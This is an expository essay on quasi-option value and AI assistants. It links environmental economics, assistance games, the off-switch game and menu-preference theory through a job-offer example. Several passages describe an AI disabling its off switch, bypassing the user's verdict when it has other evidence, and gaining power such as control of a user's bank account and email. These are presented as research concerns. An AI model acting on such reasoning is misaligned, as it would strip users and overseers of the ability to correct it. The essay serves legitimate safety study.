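# An assistant's uncertainty about its user, the user's uncertainty about themselves, and the value of keeping options open

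## Quasi-option value and the two uncertainties

Quasi-option value is the gain a decision-maker can expect from learning more before a later choice, provided they take no irreversible step in the meantime. Economists introduced the idea in 1974 to explain why a government might leave a forest standing for now even when the average forecast favours clearing it. The same reasoning is relevant to AI assistants, which act on behalf of a user. An assistant may not know what its user wants, and the user may not know either, or may not have formed a view yet. People have offered each of these as a reason for an assistant to avoid closing off its user's options, but it is far from obvious that they all support that conclusion, or do so in the same way.

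### A job offer abroad

Suppose a user has a job offer in another country and has asked an assistant to deal with it. Moving would turn out to be worth either +8 or −4 to the user, with probability 1/2 each, and the user could not undo it. Declining is worth 0. The assistant can also get the employer to hold the offer open for a month. Waiting that month reduces the user's payoff by 1, whatever they do at the end of it.

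On average, moving is worth ½ × 8 + ½ × (−4) = 2, so an assistant that had to accept or decline immediately should accept. Whether it should hold the offer instead depends on what would be learned during the month, and the same odds can describe very different users.

A user who has lived in that city before may know whether going back would be worth +8 or −4 without having told the assistant. The even odds then describe only the assistant's beliefs.

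A user who has never lived abroad may know as little as the assistant about how badly they would miss their family. But the answer may already be a fact about the user. A preference like this, which exists even if the user is unaware of it, is a settled preference.

For some users no such fact exists yet, because their values are unsettled. If a 22-year-old has never had to weigh a career against staying near home, there may be nothing about them today that determines how they will weigh the two, or how they should. In that case, the probability of 1/2 is a forecast of the view they will form rather than a guess about a view they already hold.

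The payoffs, the odds and the loss from delay are the same for all of these users, so an argument based only on those numbers leads to the same recommendation for each of them. That is a reason to be a little suspicious of the argument.

### What the economists defined

The original problem was whether to develop land when the development is irreversible and its environmental costs are not yet known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, argued that a planner should credit such a project with smaller net benefits than the usual calculation suggests. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are risk-neutral, meaning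 that they care only about the average outcome. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that this common mistake may look irrational and admits to having made it too.

The clearest statement of the resulting formula comes from Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, who uses two periods. In period 1 the decision-maker either takes the irreversible step (written 1) or holds off (written 0). Anyone who holds off gets to choose again in period 2. Between the periods the truth about an unknown quantity θ comes out. Write u₁ for what the decision-maker receives in the first period, u₂ for what they receive in the second, x for the second-period choice and E for an average over the possible values of θ. Holding off is then worth one of two amounts:

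Vˡ(0) = u₁(0) + E[ max over x of u₂(0, x, θ) ], if the decision-maker expects to learn θ before choosing again;

Vᵖ(0) = u₁(0) + max over x of E[ u₂(0, x, θ) ], if they can postpone the choice but expect to learn nothing.

The quasi-option value is the difference:

QOV = Vˡ(0) − Vᵖ(0)

Only the order of "max" and "E" has changed. Someone who learns first can pick the best action in each possible world, so their expected payoff is the average of those best results. Without learning, they must choose one action for every world, and the most they can expect is the highest average payoff of any single action. This is never more than the payoff from learning first (a case of Jensen's inequality), so the quasi-option value is never negative.

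For the job offer, u₁(0) is −1, the value of a month in limbo. If the truth comes out during the month, the user moves when moving is worth +8 and declines when it is worth −4. The average is ½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4, or 3 after subtracting 1 for the month in limbo. If nothing comes out, the best plan is still to move, for an average of 2, and waiting has only reduced the total by 1.

| Action today | Value if nobody learns anything | Value if the truth comes out within the month |
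|---|---|---|
| Accept | 2 | 2 |
| Hold the offer open | 1 | 3 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 |

The quasi-option value is 3 − 1 = 2. Including it changes the better choice from accepting to holding, by a margin of 1 in each case. All of this value comes from the half of cases in which learning lets the user avoid a move that would have left them worse off by 4.

### Which number is the option value?

The holding cost appears in both Vˡ(0) and Vᵖ(0), so it cancels out of the difference between them. If the holding cost for the month were 3 instead of 1, the quasi-option value would still be 2, but holding with learning would be worth only 1 and the user should accept at once. A positive quasi-option value is a reason to wait, but other reasons can outweigh it, as the holding cost does in this example when it exceeds 2.

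Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, relates quasi-option value to the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, describe quasi-option value as a *conditional* value of information, conditional on not having taken the irreversible step. The ordinary value of information compares the best plan with learning to the best plan without it. Here, those plans are holding, worth 3, and accepting, worth 2, so the ordinary value is 1. The conditional value is larger, at 2, because it compares holding with learning to holding without learning, which no sensible person would choose. Fisher and Hanemann show that the conditional value is always at least as large as the ordinary one.

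Traeger also compares the quasi-option value with the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck defined for business investment. Their value measures the net gain from being able to postpone, which is 1 for the job offer. The job offer is therefore a counterexample to Fisher's argument that the two values are formally equivalent. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, recommends using the name "quasi-option value" for the net figure, so by its definition the job offer has a quasi-option value of 1. Both definitions lead to the same advice, but Traeger's figure of 2 is more useful for asking where the value of waiting comes from, because it isolates the contribution of learning.

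Two other quantities have similar names. Traeger's "simple option value" is the value of still being able to act later, without any new information. For the job offer it is 1, because a postponed move is worth 2 minus the month's cost, while refusing today is worth 0. The older "option value", which Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964, is a kind of risk premium. It arises because people dislike uncertainty about whether they will want a thing or be able to get it, and Fisher notes that it can be positive or negative. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish their idea from Weisbrod's.

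Traeger's rule is to add the simple option value to the quasi-option value, and to take the irreversible step now only if its ordinary net present value is greater than that total. For the job offer, the net present value is 2, the quasi-option value is 2 and the simple option value is 1, so the assistant should hold off.

### When the value disappears

Four conditions have to hold before there is any quasi-option value to speak of.

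Quasi-option value requires an irreversible step. If the user could resign after a month and come home no worse off, accepting would leave the later choice as open as holding does, and there would be no reason to give up 1 to wait. Irreversibility comes in degrees. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, treats the perfectly irreversible step as the extreme case of a position that is costly to leave.

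There must also be uncertainty. If everyone involved knew that moving was worth +8, the difference between the best result and the best average would be zero.

For delay to have quasi-option value, the information has to arrive after someone could have taken the step and before the later choice. News that the assistant can get this afternoon, before anyone replies to the employer, will also improve the decision, but getting it doesn't require keeping the offer open for a month. If no news will ever come, delay gains nothing, according to the OECD chapter.

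Finally, the information must be able to change what the decision-maker does, a condition people tend to forget. Moving is worth more than declining whenever the probability of +8 is above one third. Suppose the month brings only a few conversations with expatriates, which will move that probability from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.4. Moving would then average 3.2 or 0.8, so the user would accept in either case. What they learned would have no value for this decision, and the month would still have reduced their payoff by 1. Graham-Tomasi proves the general version for natural resources: the prospect of better information makes a difference only if some of the possible messages would change the choice and others would not.

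The chance of such a message need not be high. Fisher and Hanemann give a partly hypothetical calculation about a wild relative of maize, found in a remote part of Mexico, from which breeders might develop a perennial crop. They assumed a 25% chance that preserving the habitat would bring any future benefit and a 90% chance that developing it would. The option value came to $0.328 billion, even though the expected future benefits were only $0.763 billion for preservation and $3.111 billion for development. A planner should have developed the land straight away only if the immediate benefits of development exceeded those of preservation by more than $0.328 billion.

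The theory has two limits. First, Fisher and Hanemann assume that what one learns does not depend on taking the step first, and they call this assumption very important. It does not hold for a user who can find out about life abroad only by going there. Second, the theory's clear results are for all-or-nothing choices. Graham-Tomasi points out that when people can choose *how much* to commit, the prospect of learning does not always favour caution, and showing that it does requires further assumptions. This second limit does not apply here because a job offer is a yes-or-no choice.

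### Two parties where the formula has one

In most of the economists' examples the unknown is a fact about the world, such as the medicinal value of a plant or the yield of a crop, while in the job offer it is a fact about the user. The formula applies to both. Graham-Tomasi lists uncertainty about people's demand for wilderness as one thing θ could stand for, and there is some evidence that people act as if they wanted time to learn what a thing is worth to them. The OECD chapter describes a 2008 survey by Corrigan and colleagues about improving the water of Clear Lake in Iowa. They estimated how much compensation people would need to commit to the improvements now instead of waiting a year and learning more about their value. The estimate was more than 75% of the average amount people would pay for the improvements, but the survey had only 158 respondents, so the exact figure deserves little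 weight.

The formula does assume that the party who is uncertain is also the one who learns and chooses. This assumption is easy to miss when the decision-maker is a planning ministry, but an assistant and its user are two parties who may know different things.

The standard model of that relationship is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues formally defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The game begins with a random draw of a state of the world and a parameter θ, which describes what the user values. The user observes θ and the assistant does not, though both know the probabilities behind the draw. They then act, watch each other act, and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Because they share a reward, the user has an incentive to teach and the assistant has an incentive to learn, without anyone having to build in those goals.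 The definition assumes that the user knows θ, and later papers also assume this. *AssistanceZero* (2025) does so while scaling the model up to a setting with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible preferences, as does *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), which studies games in which a single well-chosen action by the user can reveal the goal.

If the job offer is modelled as an assistance game, chance settles whether moving is worth +8 or −4, the user sees which, and the assistant has to infer it from what the user does, perhaps from whether they have started looking at flats. This fits the user who has lived in the city before, but not the one who has never been abroad. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) introduces a variant for the second case, in which the user doesn't know the rewards of the available options and learns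 them by experiencing the results, while the assistant sees only which options the user asks for. An assistant that always picks the option the user has requested most often does well if the user knows what they want and only occasionally asks for something else. But if the user is still learning and always asks for whatever has looked best so far, the two can get stuck on the worse option permanently.

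A user with unsettled values fits neither model. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to describing such a user by letting preferences differ from one round to the next. But nature fixes the whole sequence of preferences before play begins, so in every round the user still has a definite preference and knows what it is. The paper also proves that there are fundamental limits on learning to assist well when preferences can respond to what happened in earlier rounds.

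The quasi-option value of 2 depends on whose beliefs go into the formula. A user who already knows what moving is worth to them gains nothing by waiting. If it is worth +8, holding the offer for a month reduces that to 7; if it is worth −4, they would decline, and holding the offer turns a 0 into a −1. The assistant, which starts from even odds and expects to find out within the month, values the same delay at 3 and accepting now at 2. When the user has never been abroad, both parties start from even odds, and better listening by the assistant is not enough because the user has nothing definite to tell it yet. When the user's values are unsettled, they may end the month with a firm opinion that did not exist at the start, and this may or may not count as information. These cases leave open whose uncertainty the month must resolve for the quasi-option value of 2 to exist.

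## The view that the assistant's uncertainty is the source

The best-developed answer comes from Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel, Rohin Shah and others who work on assistance games. In their models, the user's preferences are fixed, and the user knows them well enough to act on them. Only the assistant has anything to learn, so any value in waiting must come from its uncertainty.

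Hadfield-Menell and Dragan recognise that people don't always know what they want, and worked with Chan and colleagues on the assistive bandit, where the user is still learning. But assistance games began as a response to a different problem. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by one of the assistive bandit's authors, a naive plan for aligning AI in those years was to collect a huge record of human behaviour, infer a reward function from it (a numerical score for how much people value each outcome) and train an AI to maximise that function. One problem with this plan is that a machine that treats its inferred goal as final has no reason to change course when somebody objects.

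### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) start from Russell's remark that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. A machine that is sure of its goal has a reason to stay switched on, whatever the goal is, even if nobody gave it an instinct for self-preservation. They ask what would have to change for such a machine not to disable its off switch.

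Their game has two players and one possible action. Write U for what the action is worth to the user. The user knows U, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant moves first and has three choices:

- Act at once, bypassing the user. Both receive U.
- Switch itself off. Both receive 0.
- Propose the action and wait for the user's verdict. If the user allows it, both receive U; if the user switches the assistant off, both receive 0.

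For the job offer, acting at once means accepting without asking. Switching off means dropping the matter, which amounts to declining. Proposing means telling the user the assistant is about to accept and waiting for a yes or no.

A rational user says yes when U is positive and no when it is negative. Proposing is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. An assistant that doesn't ask can get only the better of E[U] and 0. The incentive to wait is the difference:

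Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

For the job offer, this is 4 − 2 = 2. This is the quasi-option value formula without a holding cost, so the gain over accepting immediately is the full 2. In the earlier version, the month of waiting reduced that gain to 1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite none of the environmental economists, but they make the connection to the value of information themselves. The assistant learns from the user's verdict whether U is positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their argument exactly analogous to the theorem that free information never has negative expected value.

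Their own theorem is that Δ is never negative if the user is rational, and that it is strictly positive whenever the assistant gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative. The proof rewrites Δ as the smaller of two gains:

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) }

Asking gains 8 half the time compared with dropping the job offer, for an average gain of 4. If the assistant would otherwise accept the offer blindly, asking avoids a loss of 4 half the time, for an average gain of 2. The assistant would otherwise have accepted, so the relevant gain is 2. Neither gain can be negative, and both are positive as long as the offer's value could be either positive or negative.

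The result holds even for a very confident assistant, but it is weaker than it may seem. If the assistant saw a 99% chance that moving was worth +8 and a 1% chance that it was worth −4, Δ would be only 0.04, and almost any loss from asking would outweigh it. If getting an answer still took a month and reduced the payoff by 1, the assistant should accept without asking once it was more than 75% sure that moving was worth +8. A user who already knows the answer can usually give it in a minute, which is a large part of the argument's appeal.

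More uncertainty generally strengthens the incentive. For beliefs that follow a normal distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that Δ rises with the spread of the distribution and falls as its average moves away from zero. In the job offer example, if the average value of moving stays at 2 but the two possible values are +12 and −8, Δ rises to 4. With +5 and −1 it falls to ½, and with +3 and +1 it disappears, because the assistant already knows what the verdict will be.

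This is the strongest reason to think the value of waiting comes from the assistant's uncertainty. The user's certainty about what they want is the same in those versions of the example. Only the assistant's beliefs about the user change, and the value of waiting changes with them.

The assistant's uncertainty isn't enough on its own, though. If the user's verdict had nothing to do with U, as with a coin toss, proposing would be worth some fraction of E[U], which is never more than the value of the better of acting and stopping. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace the incentive to both uncertainty about what the user prefers and the assumption that the user chooses well. They add in a footnote that an off switch could be useful even to an assistant that knew the user's preferences perfectly, because the user might know a fact about the world that the assistant doesn't. So the incentive depends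 on the user knowing something relevant that the assistant doesn't, such as their own preferences.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people cannot write down their preferences correctly, which is why the assistant starts out uncertain. The user only has to recognise, when the assistant makes a proposal, whether it is better than doing nothing. For the job offer, they must know whether moving is better than staying, but not by how much. However, the user who has never lived abroad doesn't know this when the assistant asks.

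### Users who make mistakes

Nobody always chooses well, so the next step is to allow for a user who makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler is a very poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

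Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if an assistant is certain of the user's preferences, waiting for the user's decision is optimal only if the user is perfectly rational. An assistant certain that moving is worth +8 expects 8 from accepting the offer but 7.6 from asking a user who turns down one good offer in twenty, so it doesn't ask. This is sensible if the certainty is justified, but a mistakenly certain assistant would reason the same way, and they warn that overconfident machines will be difficult to correct.

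For cases in between, they use a "noisily rational" user, who is more likely to choose wrongly when little is at stake. Such a user allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how erratic they are. At β = 0 the user is rational, and as β grows the verdict approaches a coin toss. With β = 4, the user in the job example would say yes to a good move 88% of the time and to a bad one 27% of the time. Asking would then be worth just under 3, still clearly better than accepting at 2. With β = 10 the figures are 69% and 40%, asking is worth about 1.96, and the assistant does very slightly better by accepting on its own.

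If the assistant's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive has a neat form:

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which the user's chance of saying yes rises with U, and C is the event that the user overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is the gain from the interruptions' dependence on U, and the second is the loss they would cause if they were independent of U. The assistant should wait when its uncertainty, multiplied by the user's responsiveness to what is really good for them, exceeds that loss. If users were on average less likely to allow better actions, waiting could never be the best choice.

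Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that normal distributions and this particular error curve are often unnatural assumptions. Their model allows any beliefs and reduces irrationality to a probability of picking the worse of the two options. In the job offer example, if the user errs with probability ε, asking is worth ½ × 8 × (1 − ε) − ½ × 4 × ε, or 4 − 6ε.

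| User's error rate | Ask, immediate answer | Ask, answer takes the month | Accept without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1/6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If the answer would come immediately, the assistant should therefore ask unless the user is wrong more than a third of the time. If the answer would take a month, that threshold drops to one sixth.

The kind of error matters too, and Wängberg and colleagues let the error rate differ between good actions and bad ones. If the user never refuses a good action but sometimes agrees to a bad one, asking is never worse than going ahead without asking, because the assistant would have taken the bad action anyway. If the user is timid, and always refuses bad actions but also refuses good ones half the time, asking is worth exactly 2 and has no advantage left. Timid users therefore weaken the assistant's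 reason to ask when its default is to go ahead.

All of these users know what they want. Wängberg and colleagues write that the human knows the utility function "by definition". Their examples of error are inconsistent choices and decisions needed faster than a person can make them, such as stock trades within milliseconds. A user who is unsure what the move is worth to them has a different problem. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) can represent something similar, because it gives both players only partial observations.

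Making an assistant extremely uncertain so that it always asks would make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who builds an assistant for unknown customers, each of whom provides a noisy indication of their preferences. The assistant produced the most value when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Inflating the uncertainty beyond that made it more inclined to wait and reduced its value, more sharply when it had more actions to choose from. An assistant needs some information about its user to make a proposal worth approving.

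Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a further limitation. In their game, the user's verdict is the *only* way to learn about U. If there were another way, the assistant might disable its off switch, learn about U that way and then decide alone. An assistant with ten years of the user's messages might read them, conclude that moving is worth +8 and accept. If it were right, nothing would be lost under the model. In this theory, the user's say has value because it is evidence, so better evidence could replace it.

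### When the answer comes later

In the off-switch game, the human decides immediately, so the assistant never has to choose what to do while it waits. Quasi-option value is mainly of interest when there is such a wait.

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns to maximise a numerical reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine unsure which reward function is correct can use the average of the candidates, and behave exactly as it would if it kept track of them all, only if it cannot learn more about the reward. Using this well-known shortcut when there is more to learn is the mistake Henry found among planners.

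Shah and colleagues took up this issue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Ananthakrishnan and colleagues credit them with showing that an assistant in an assistance game can satisfy preferences better than reward learning, which estimates the user's reward function from feedback and then optimises the estimate. Another of the group's results, which *AssistanceZero* relies on, helps explain why. If the user behaves according to some stable pattern, finding the best assistant reduces to a planning problem with one decision-maker and a hidden fact. A good plan for such a problem covers what to do now and what to do after each thing the user might later say or do, so the assistant's current steps should suit the feedback it expects later.

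Suppose the assistant expects to hear on Friday whether the user wants the job. On Monday it might book a visa appointment, which it can cancel, and keep the lease on the user's flat. An assistant that acted only on its current estimate would give notice on the flat, because moving is worth 2 on average.

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) used this idea to explain why an assistant should avoid side effects. A robot rewarded for crossing a room may break the furniture on its way, because its reward doesn't account for the furniture. The paper suggests thinking of such a side effect as a loss of potential value under the true reward function, which the robot doesn't yet know.

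In the game, the user knows the true reward function from the start but says nothing until a random moment, then reveals all of it. The assistant cannot hurry this moment or learn anything beforehand. Afterward it does the best it can with the answer, so the problem is what it should do before then.

They prove that the best policy maximises the sum of two quantities. One is the average reward that the assistant collects while waiting. The other, which they call POWER, measures the assistant's position when the answer arrives: take every goal the user might turn out to have, work out the best the assistant could do for each from that position, and average the results. As with quasi-option value, the "max" comes inside the average. If the answer has the same probability p of arriving at each step, the assistant can behave optimally by treating each state s as if its reward were

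R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*(s)]

and discounting the future by an extra factor of 1 − p. V*(s) is the most the assistant could achieve from s if it knew the true reward function R. The likelier an answer is at the next step, the more weight flexibility gets. Turner and colleagues compare this to an Uber driver who has no passenger yet and heads for a spot from which many likely customers are close, and to an empty restaurant that prepares for a range of orders.

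In the job offer example, suppose the employer will keep extending the offer by a month, each extension reduces the value of the outcome by 1, and the user has a probability p of answering in any given month. The answer takes 1/p months on average, so waiting for it is worth 4 − 1/p. If the answer is sure to come within the first month, waiting is worth 3, as before. If p is below one half, the assistant should accept immediately. Turner and colleagues derive a general result for the limiting case, in which the expected wait grows without limit and the assistant can do no better than maximise average reward.

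The theory also helps to explain some earlier methods. Attainable utility preservation, for instance, penalises an assistant for any action that changes its ability to pursue a set of other goals. Turner's group had previously found that agents with this penalty avoided irreversible changes even when the other goals were random, and still pursued their main goal. Turner and colleagues show that optimal behaviour in their game can take a similar form. They then compared agents with and without the penalty in two small simulated worlds. In one, an agent could push a crate into a corner and never get it out again. They scored both agents on goals that neither had seen, with the true goal arriving at step 10 of 20, and present the results as support for their formal account.

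There are two reasons for caution about treating this as a complete theory of why an assistant should keep options open, although it looks very much like one. The first is that the model includes a delay before the user gives the answer, but no reason why a user who knows the answer wouldn't give it today. Turner and colleagues call this part of their model simplistic, though they think it captures many real situations.

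The other is more serious. POWER measures what the *assistant* can do. Turner and colleagues warn that increasing it may be a bad idea in some environments, because an assistant might prevent people from correcting it to pursue its present objective, or go so far away that they can no longer reach it. In the job example, an assistant would have more options if it controlled the user's bank account, email and signature, and it could carry out either answer more quickly. But it would also be much harder to stop, which would leave the user with fewer options.

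### Inferring a goal by watching

For years, researchers had solved only toy assistance games. *AssistanceZero* tackles a much larger one in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. The player knows which house to build, and the assistant has to figure it out. Each correct placement or removal of a block adds 1 to their shared reward, and each wrong one subtracts 1.

With a standard training method, the assistant learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses were wrong. This inaction differs from the deference in the off-switch game, although the two could look similar from the outside. The new method trains a neural network to predict the target house and the player's next moves, then uses those predictions to search ahead. With a simulated player, the resulting assistant built about 26% of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179.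 An assistant that imitated a human helper built about 3%. Real participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. The new assistant also learned from correction. When it had made the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

These are good results on inferring what someone wants, but they provide much less evidence about waiting. A misplaced block is easy to remove, removing it earns back the lost point, and no choice in the game is as hard to undo as moving abroad. The study was also designed so that players knew what they wanted. In the sessions that supplied training data, they saw the target house as a transparent blueprint over the game, and in the final study they had a practice round with it. *AssistanceZero* proposes training chatbots in the same way, with one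 language model playing a user who has a written description of a task and another judging whether the assistant has completed it. The assistant would have good reason to ask clarifying questions, but the simulated user's description would likewise always contain the answer.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how quickly an assistant can learn if it reads a knowledgeable user correctly. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks, and each has one left to place. One possible shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants the first shape and places a block at the side. A robot that takes this literally reasons that the side is the only correct place for the first shape and one of two correct places for the second, so the odds of the first shape double. If the robot gave the first shape a probability of 25% beforehand,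 it now gives it 40%, so it still favors the second and builds the wrong structure. The person could not have prevented this by placing their block differently.

A robot does better if it expects the person to be *communicating*. Someone who wanted the second shape could have put the block on top and removed all doubt, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in games where every goal has its own such signal, and sending it carries no penalty, one move by a fully rational person is enough to reveal the goal. They describe the robot as corrigible and maximally empowering, because the person can convey and achieve any goal regardless of what the robot first believed.

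An assistant of this sort has a reason to keep options open only until the user acts once. This works very well if the user knows what they want. But someone might look at flats abroad because they are undecided about moving, and an assistant that treated every action as a deliberate signal would conclude that they had decided to go.

In their learning guarantees, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues relax a different assumption by letting the user's preference change from one round to the next. They measure success against the best fixed pair of strategies that the user and assistant could have chosen in hindsight. Their efficient algorithms eventually achieve, on average, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that benchmark. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false. If the user and assistant agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall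 from the 63% shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds (ignoring logarithmic factors).

A guarantee about averages is reassuring when an assistant orders lunch every day, but less so when someone makes a decision only once. In this model, each round's payoff depends only on what happens in that round, so an early mistake never removes a later option. Without irreversible steps, there is no quasi-option value. The user may want something different tomorrow, but they always know what they want now.

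The guarantees also require the preferences to be fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show why with a game in which the assistant scores only by naming the user's current preference, and the user has fewer signals than there are preferences. With three preferences and two signals, the best code in hindsight works in at least two thirds of rounds. But an opponent who has watched all the earlier rounds can always choose a preference that the pair will communicate correctly at most half the time. The pair therefore scores at least one sixth of a point per round less than the best code on average, however long they play.

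That opponent is deliberately hostile, so the proof doesn't describe an ordinary assistant influencing an ordinary user. But it does show that the guarantee can't cover every way preferences might respond to earlier rounds. The guarantee can cover a user who changes their mind every morning about living abroad, but not one who warms to the idea because the assistant keeps showing them beautiful flats.

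## The view that the user's uncertainty about their own tastes is the source

Suppose an assistant asks a user who has never lived abroad whether they want a job abroad. The user is no better informed than the assistant and says yes because moving looks better on average. The answer is honest, but the assistant learns nothing from it, so asking is no better than accepting the offer straight away. If the user will know their own mind in a month, though, keeping the offer open until then is still the better choice.

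Since the early 1960s, economists have modeled people who keep options open because they do not yet know what they will want.

### Choosing a menu before choosing a meal

Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, tried to describe a planner who allows for later changes in their own ranking of outcomes. In a paper for the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans summed up the aim as a present preference for flexibility in future preferences. Such a planner gives something up today "to leave open more doors in the future", as Koopmans said in the discussion there. For example, they might build machinery that can make many kinds of goods, although specialised machinery would be cheaper if they already knew what the economy would produce. Koopmans admitted that these ideas had not been developed very far and would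 be hard to formalise.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, models a person who chooses twice. Today they choose a menu, meaning a set of options, and later they choose one item from it. If M stands for moving and S for staying, accepting the job today amounts to choosing the menu {M}, declining it amounts to choosing {S}, and holding the offer open amounts to choosing {M, S}.

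People who know exactly what they will want should rank each menu by its best item. If they know they will want to move, {M, S} is exactly as good as {M}, because they will never use the other option. They can't rank {M, S} strictly above both {M} and {S}. Anyone who does is behaving as if they might want either option.

Kreps's theorem makes this general. It requires that a menu is never worse than a smaller menu contained in it. It also requires that if adding some options to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them to a larger version of that menu doesn't help either. Anyone with a consistent ranking that meets these conditions ranks menus as if by the formula

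V(x) = Σ over s in S of [ max over b in x of U(b, s) ]

Here x is a menu, b is an option on it, and S is the set of possible future tastes, which economists call subjective states. U(b, s) is how good option b is under taste s. The person expects to learn their taste and then pick the best option on the menu, and V adds up the values of those picks across all the tastes in S. U already includes any probabilities, so a half chance that moving is worth +8 appears as 4.

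| Menu | Taste 1: loves living abroad | Taste 2: misses home | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| {M} | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| {S} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {M, S} | 4 | 0 | 4 |

These are the totals from the earlier versions of the job offer before subtracting the holding cost, and the gap of 2 between {M, S} and {M} is again the quasi-option value. The environmental economists started with uncertainty and calculated the value of waiting, whereas Kreps infers that someone is uncertain from how much they value having the choice later.

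Kenneth Arrow, who helped introduce quasi-option value in 1974, proposed in 1995 that the same sum could measure a person's freedom. Each possible set of tastes gets a probability, and a menu offers more freedom if its best option is worth more on average across those sets. In *Freedom and Social Choice* (2006), Arrow gave this interpretation only mild support.

### Identifying the tastes, and wanting fewer options

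Under Kreps's theorem, very different lists of future tastes can explain the same ranking of menus. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give the example of someone who ranks menus only by length, preferring longer ones. Suppose there are three options, A, B and C. One explanation is that the person has three possible future tastes, each of which makes a different option worth 1 and the others nothing. Menus of one, two and three items then score 1, 2 and 3. Another explanation is that the three possible tastes are A over C over B, B over A over C, and C over B over A, with the options worth 3, 2 and 1 in order of preference. The scores are then 6, 8 and 9, which put the menus in the same order.

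Dekel and colleagues solve this by letting menus include lotteries. Suppose the menu contains A and a coin toss between B and C. Whether the person would want to add a coin toss between A and B depends on which explanation is right. The added toss would never be the best choice under the first explanation, but under the second it would be if they turned out to prefer B to A and A to C. Dekel and colleagues prove that with menus like these, essentially only one set of future tastes fits a person's ranking, as long as each future taste follows the standard rules for valuing gambles.

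Dekel and colleagues were mainly interested in people who can't list everything that might happen. Someone who has never lived abroad, for example, may have no idea what would make it wonderful or miserable. The model doesn't require them to have such a list, only to rank menus as though they might later judge the options in several different ways. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether people actually foresee those judgments.

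They also drop the requirement that a bigger menu is never worse. A person may expect to be tempted, may find a long menu hard to think about, or may gain a strategic advantage from limiting their own choices. In the additive version of the model, the tastes that make someone want to commit enter the sum with a minus sign. Suppose the user expects to lose their nerve during the month, when staying will look better than moving by an amount k. The menu {M, S} is then worth 4 − k, while {M} is still worth 2. If k is more than 2, the user would prefer the assistant to accept today and remove the temptation, even if the month cost nothing.

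Uncertainty about one's future tastes can be a reason to close options off. If a user distrusts a preference they might later have, an assistant that always kept options open would fail them, although the user's distrust may be mistaken.

### What a ranking of menus can't show

Kreps claims only that people with such rankings behave *as if* they were uncertain about their future tastes. Someone could have the same ranking because they expect to discover a taste they already have, because they expect their tastes to change, or because their tastes fluctuate. Witsenhausen (1974), in *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, warned long-range planners that political or psychological changes might make future preferences incompatible with the initial ones. *Dynamic Preference for Flexibility* models the behaviour with temporary shocks to taste.

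The ranking of menus could be the same in all these cases, but the reason for holding the job offer would differ. Changing moods are a good reason to want two dishes on tonight's menu, but a poor reason to put off moving abroad. Suppose a user's enthusiasm for living abroad changes from week to week. At the end of the month they will know how they feel that week. But the move would last for years, and over that time the good and bad weeks might average out to about 2, whatever the user's mood when they decided.

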